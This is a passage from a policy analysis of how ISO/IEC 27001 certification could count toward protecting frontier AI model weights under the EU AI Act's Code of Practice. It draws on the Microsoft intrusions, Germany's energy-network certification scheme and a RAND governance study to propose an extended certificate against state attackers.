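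Equifax's failures were ordinary ones that the standard is supposed to address. Annex A has controls for software flaws and for monitoring, and an auditor who happened to check the right server might have found the problem. The case is therefore evidence about how reliably certified companies apply basic controls. It also illustrates why those controls matter against states, which don't need an exotic attack when they can use an unpatched server.

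The 2023 theft at Microsoft is more like the theft of model weights. Attackers linked to China obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, and used it to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. Microsoft's online email service was part of its ISO/IEC 27001 programme. In *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft had made the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack.

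Like model weights, the key was a digital secret that an attacker could copy without removing the original. Microsoft learned of the theft only after the State Department noticed unusual activity in its mailboxes and reported it, and the board found that Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had obtained the key. The attackers were detected only because they used the key on systems that a customer was monitoring. A state that copied a frontier model could run it in its own data centre, where no customer would notice.

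In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, this time by a Russian intelligence service. The attackers guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second form of identification, and used its permissions to reach the email of senior managers and security staff. An organisation with excellent controls on its commercial services could still lose valuable information through a forgotten test system. A developer whose certificate covers only its products faces the same danger from stray checkpoints.

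### The public record of weight theft

By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that an intruder had broken into a frontier developer and stolen the weights of a closed model. The two cases RAND counts were different. In 2023, somebody posted online a copy of a model that Meta had given to approved researchers. In 2024, a Mistral model leaked, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both cases became known because the weights appeared publicly online, whereas a spy would keep stolen weights secret.

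In 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviews assessed how well the companies could prevent such a theft, so they do not show whether one had happened.

The public can learn of a secret theft only if the developer or a government notices it, which is difficult when the original files remain in place. Someone must then establish that the intruder copied the weights and did not merely gain access to them. Those who know must also be willing to disclose the theft, but a developer might fear for its reputation, and an intelligence agency might not want to reveal how it found out.

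Each of these steps makes the absence of a confirmed theft weaker evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 20%. If 90% of such thefts became public, the absence of any confirmed case should lower that estimate to about 2%. If only 10% became public, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. Given what RAND's experts said about the secrecy of state attacks, the 10% figure is probably closer to the truth.

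This is a familiar difficulty with AI risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. With espionage, conclusive data might never arrive, so waiting may not help.

If no frontier developer has had a publicly confirmed theft of model weights, developers with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate have the same record as those without one, so that record does not count in favour of certification either.

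A developer could make its own clean record stronger evidence by measuring how often it would notice a theft. For example, it could have testers try to copy a worthless file the size of its latest model, without warning the security team. If the team caught 18 of 20 attempts, a year without alarms would be fairly good evidence against a theft by anyone no more skilled than the testers, but it would be very weak evidence if the team caught only two.

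## How a certificate could count in EU compliance, and what would have to be added

Nothing in the AI Act stops a developer from offering its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as evidence that it protects its weights. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice would normally do this in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office before placing a model on the market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The certificate helps the developer establish some of what the Model Report must show, but is almost irrelevant to the rest.

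### Where the Code leaves room for a certificate

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate. The Code's security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires providers to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

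Measure 6.1 requires the provider to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". This goes further than ISO/IEC 27001, which names no attackers, but it doesn't explicitly include states. A developer could argue that it expects no state to target its model, which would put its goal at roughly RAND's SL3, the level for criminals and insiders. That would be hard to defend for a leading model, because the provider also has to consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later, and intelligence services would want a model that is good at finding software flaws.

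Under Measure 6.2, the provider implements the defences it needs to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can phase measures in as its models become more capable. Measure 7.3 requires it to explain in the Model Report how its defences meet the goal, including how far they align with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance" (the Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example). Under Measure 7.4, the provider attaches any available reports from independent security reviews.

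| Step | What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Security Goal (6.1) | The developer has a process for identifying threats | Whether the goal includes states |
| Defences (6.2) | Auditors sampled the controls within the scope | Whether the scope includes every copy of the weights, and whether the developer has the measures that Annex A lacks |
| Explanation (7.3) | The developer's management practices follow an international standard | Whether the defences would stop the attackers in the goal |
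| External reviews (7.4) | An independent body examined the management system | Whether anyone has tried to steal the weights |

The certificate is most useful under Measure 7.3, because ISO/IEC 27001 is clearly a relevant international standard. A developer could cite it instead of describing staff training and incident procedures at length. But alignment with standards is only part of what the developer has to explain. A developer that aims to stop standard cyber operations by leading states would still need to tell the AI Office what happens if an engineer takes a bribe, or if an attacker has a zero-day for the computers that host the accelerators.

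It is less clear whether a certification audit counts as a security review under Measure 7.4. The certification body is independent and reviews security, but the measure refers to the reviews in Appendix 4.5, which is mainly about testing and monitoring defences. A developer would lose little by attaching the full audit report and letting the AI Office decide. Measure 7.4 is also subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so a developer may be able to leave out an unfavourable report if its contract with the reviewers keeps their findings secret.

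The Code also changes whom the developer has to convince that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under ISO/IEC 27001, approval from the developer's own risk owner is enough. Under the Code, the provider has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, with a safety margin in case attackers get around its defences. In the earlier theft example, the estimate would include the €50 billion loss to everyone else. One format the Code suggests combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. The provider still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it may proceed only if it finds that the risk meets them, and it has to justify that finding in detail to the AI Office, which can also read the criteria.

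### Why it gives no presumption of compliance

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so the Commission has to treat the provider as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. A European standard provides this presumption once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose. The presumption extends only to the obligations that the standard covers.

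CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 27001 as a European standard, but adoption without harmonisation creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. There appears to be no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet, and the closest draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is for high-risk systems.

Citing ISO/IEC 27001 in its present form could make weights less safe. A developer that had planned its defences only against criminals could then claim a presumption that its cybersecurity was adequate, and the Commission would have to gather evidence to rebut it. To justify that presumption, a standard would have to specify which systems are in scope and which attackers the defences must stop.

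Signing the Code doesn't create the presumption either. A developer that hasn't signed might try to rely mainly on a certificate, but it would have to supply the rest of the argument itself, starting with which attackers it means to stop. The Commission can now demand the risk assessment and other documents behind a certificate, but neither Article 55 nor the Code's security measures set how much the certificate itself should count.

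### How Germany made a certificate count

German energy law requires operators of electricity and gas networks to give their computer systems adequate protection, a duty as vague as the one in the AI Act. But the law also defines protection as adequate if the operator complies with an official catalogue of security requirements and documents that it does. According to Bitkom and VKU's *Praxisleitfaden IT-Sicherheitskatalog* (2015), a guide from two industry associations, an operator may not choose its own measures instead.

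The network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, published this catalogue in August 2015 after consulting Germany's cybersecurity agency. The catalogue's central requirement is a certified management system that meets ISO/IEC 27001, with additional guidance for the systems that control energy supply. The regulator also prescribed the scope, which includes every central or local application, system and component necessary for running the network securely.

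Bitkom and VKU advise operators applying this rule to include even a remote substation if an intruder there could reach the rest of the network. They also warn against leaving equipment out because it uses an obscure proprietary protocol. Operators have to draw a plan of all the systems in scope, showing each system's technologies and its connections to other networks. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a map of every system that can reach a checkpoint.

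Each operator also names a contact who can tell the regulator immediately about progress, security incidents and their causes. The operator receives a certificate separate from the ordinary ISO/IEC 27001 one. Bundesnetzagentur and the national accreditation body developed it "on the basis of" the standard, so auditors have to check the regulator's additions too.

According to GUTcert, a certification body that runs the courses, the auditors must complete training in how energy networks and plants operate, on top of meeting the general requirements for ISO/IEC 27001 auditors. The regulator has to recognise the course, and auditors need further training at least every three years. Nobody requires the auditor of an AI developer to know how confidential computing works.

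Bundesnetzagentur has since proposed revising the system. Its *Update to cyber security requirements in the energy sector* (2025) announced drafts that combine the catalogue for networks with the 2018 catalogue for power plants and bring both closer to ISO/IEC 27001. The regulator's president cited changing geopolitical threats. In *Überarbeitung der IT-Sicherheitskataloge (IT-SiKat)*, GUTcert expected that operators would have to file their Statement of Applicability with the certificate, and reported that the regulator was considering asking for evidence of how they had determined the scope. A regulator with the same documents from OpenAI or Google could probably tell whether their certificates cover training clusters.

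The German precedent supports only part of what weights would need. The catalogue specifies what operators have to protect but leaves many of the measures to them. Bitkom and VKU explain that an operator has to identify every connection between a substation and the outside world and decide how to defend it, rather than simply being told to use virus scanners. An operator could underestimate a state attacker and still be certified. Everyone notices a power cut, but a theft of weights might never come to light, so an AI regulator would have fewer failures than an energy regulator to help it improve its rules.

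### The withdrawn route for sector standards

ISO and IEC used to have a standard for writing this kind of addition. ISO/IEC 27009, whose second edition appeared in 2020, set rules for extending ISO/IEC 27001 to a particular sector. A sector standard could add a requirement, refine an existing one, or interpret it for the sector. It couldn't remove or invalidate anything in ISO/IEC 27001, so an organisation that met the sector standard's requirements would also meet the general ones.

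In one of its examples, which would suit model weights well, a sector standard with extra controls refines clause 6.1.3 so that organisations have to compare the controls they have selected with those extra controls as well as with Annex A. If the extra controls included confidential computing, a developer would have to include it in its Statement of Applicability or give a reason for leaving it out. A refinement of clause 6.1.2 could similarly require every risk assessment to consider theft by a leading state.

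IEC lists ISO/IEC 27009 as withdrawn on 3 May 2023, and the proposal for a new project on the subject was abandoned the same day. Anyone writing a sector standard for frontier AI would therefore have no current official template. This is inconvenient but not much of an obstacle, since Germany's Bundesnetzagentur published its catalogue in 2015, the year before the first edition of ISO/IEC 27009 came out.

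The rules for certificates are a bigger constraint. ISO/IEC 27006-1 doesn't allow an ordinary certificate to certify conformity with an additional set of controls, so a developer can't just have the weight protection controls added to its certificate. An extended certificate would need a separate scheme with its own rules for auditors, as in Germany.

### An extended certificate for weights

Such a scheme would add five things to ISO/IEC 27001. The numbers in this table are only illustrations:

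| Addition | A requirement that an auditor could check | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed scope | The scope includes every copy of the weights, and every system that can read one, from the first checkpoint until deletion | Certificates that cover only products |
| Named attackers | The risk assessment includes an OC4 operation, and managers may not simply accept that risk | Freedom to plan only for criminals |
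| Mandatory controls | Copying the whole model over the network would take more than a year | Controls with no minimum strength |
| Adversarial testing | Outsiders try to steal a dummy file as large as the model, without warning the security team | Audits that rely on interviews and samples |
| Specialist auditors | The regulator assigns a team that includes experts in chip security and counter-intelligence | Generalists whom the developer chooses and pays |

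The named attacker matters most because it determines how strong the other requirements have to be. An OC4 attacker (a leading cyber power running a standard operation) can wait a year, so a bandwidth limit that delays it by a month is not enough by itself. If it can recruit an employee, no single employee should be able to export the weights. It may also have zero-days, so a single software flaw shouldn't be enough to defeat the bandwidth limit. An auditor could check each of these requirements without deciding how likely an attack is.

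Naming an attacker also limits the developer's freedom to replace the Code's measures with weaker ones. For example, strict administrator permissions might be an adequate substitute for confidential computing against a criminal outside the company, but they would fail against an OC4 attacker, who could recruit one of the administrators.

A developer can buy a fairly realistic test of its defences against OC3 attackers, the class that includes criminal syndicates, because such a group has only about ten people. Ten testers working 60 days each at €1,500 a day would cost €900,000. An OC4 operation takes about 22,000 person-days, which would cost €33 million at the same rate. Even with that budget, the testers couldn't legally blackmail an engineer or secretly alter chips at a factory.

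Testers can get around some of these limits by starting with advantages that a state would have to work for. The developer could give them an administrator's password, the cooperation of one employee and a way past one software defence, then see whether the remaining defences hold. This would show the developer what happens if a state obtains those advantages, but not whether a state could obtain them.

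A clean test result is weak evidence unless it comes from many attempts. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring that figure below 5%. Real attempts by the same team are not fully independent, so the evidence would be weaker than these figures suggest. A state may also know techniques that the testers don't.

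### Inspectors, industry schemes and embedded evaluators

A certificate is only one way to check a developer's security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared possible approaches for the United States. For this RAND study they examined seven American regimes for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They then rated four options:

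| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Government approval of AI for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Only the first option's rating includes defence against states. That option would involve in-person inspections, government penetration testing, whistleblower protection, and the power to suspend a developer's operations. The industry scheme would have outside audits and a public register of certified companies. Mitch and colleagues expect it to set weaker requirements because participation would be voluntary and strict rules might put companies off. They also see advantages, since developers would contribute technical expertise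 and might take rules they had helped to write more seriously.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about schemes that don't exist, so they are weaker evidence than measurements would be. They also apply imperfectly to Europe, because much of the problem with industry certification is that it is voluntary, whereas the AI Act's duty already applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk on the EU market. A scheme like Germany's, in which private auditors check compliance with a regulator's requirements, falls between the first and third options.

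The study's account of why regimes succeed may be more useful than its ratings. Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. A regime that is weak in any of these leaves more gaps in security. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate mostly provides verification. An extended certificate would add definite requirements, but the AI Office would still need staff who could understand the results, and it would have to be willing to act on them.

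Verification also makes enforcement more effective. In the earlier example, only a fine of more than €10 billion for losing the weights would persuade the developer to adopt a measure that costs it a net €250 million a year. The AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so only a company with a turnover above €330 billion could face such a fine. But if inspectors can establish that the measure is missing, the Commission can fine the developer without waiting for a theft. A fine of just over €250 million for each year without the measure would then be enough, and a company with a turnover of about €8.4 billion could face that.

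In late 2026 frontier developers also accepted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. An evaluator who is there for months could notice that a temporary exemption from last spring is still in force, which an auditor checking 25 accounts might miss. But an evaluator who specialises in model behaviour may not be able to assess a server room or a chip. Evaluators with access to sensitive systems also add to the number of insiders. Evaluators would be most useful to a regulator if their agreements covered weight security and let them report directly to the AI Office.

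### Cost, delay and secrecy

Germany could spread the cost of its scheme over hundreds of companies. In 2015 it had almost 900 electricity distributors and 700 gas distributors. An AI scheme might have ten customers, so if it cost €10 million to set up, each would have to pay €1 million before its first audit. That is a lot compared with the cost of an ordinary certification audit, but not compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

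The defences would cost far more than the audit. A hardware limit on outgoing data might force a developer to redesign its clusters, while competitors elsewhere might not face the same requirement. This is a serious objection to requiring protection against states, but it applies equally whether a regulator enforces the requirement through certificates or its own inspectors.

The cost of duplicate audits is easier to avoid. When Bundesnetzagentur proposed its revision, the municipal utilities' association VKU (2025) objected that certifying a company whose network another company runs is superfluous. AI developers that rent data centres could make a similar complaint. The scheme could accept the cloud provider's existing certificate for guards and power supplies, so that auditors examine only what that certificate leaves out. This would work only if both certificates covered the same site,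 which an auditor would have to confirm.

The German experience also suggests that a new scheme would be slow. Operators had until the end of January 2018 to get certified, almost two and a half years after the catalogue appeared. The revision proposed in May 2025 was still unfinished in January 2026, when TÜV NORD's *Neues Energiewirtschaftsgesetz* reported that the regulator was accepting audits under the old rules. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in two and a half years, so a fixed list of controls might be out of date before the first audit.

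The AI Office could ask providers now for the information a scheme would cover: the scope of their certificate, the attackers in their Security Goal, the time needed to copy the weights, and the result of testers' last attempt to steal them. A developer could also commission an extended audit privately and attach the report under Measure 7.4. Once a scheme existed, the regulator could keep numbers such as the minimum copying time in an annex and revise them without rewriting the rest of the scheme.

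Keeping the evidence secret is a harder problem. A file describing every defence around a frontier model would be very useful to an intelligence service, and the auditors who compiled it would become targets. The scheme could reduce this risk by keeping the evidence on the developer's premises and publishing only the scope, the class of attacker and the date. This might even be safer than the present arrangement under Measure 7.3, in which providers send the AI Office a description of all their security measures. A short conclusion from trusted auditors could replace some of that detail.

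Trust between governments is another difficulty. Most of the leading developers are American, and some of the strongest defences may depend on classified contracts or intelligence from the US government. That government might refuse to let EU-appointed auditors see those defences. The EU would then have to choose between a certificate that left them out and one that relied on American inspectors, whose evidence it couldn't check.
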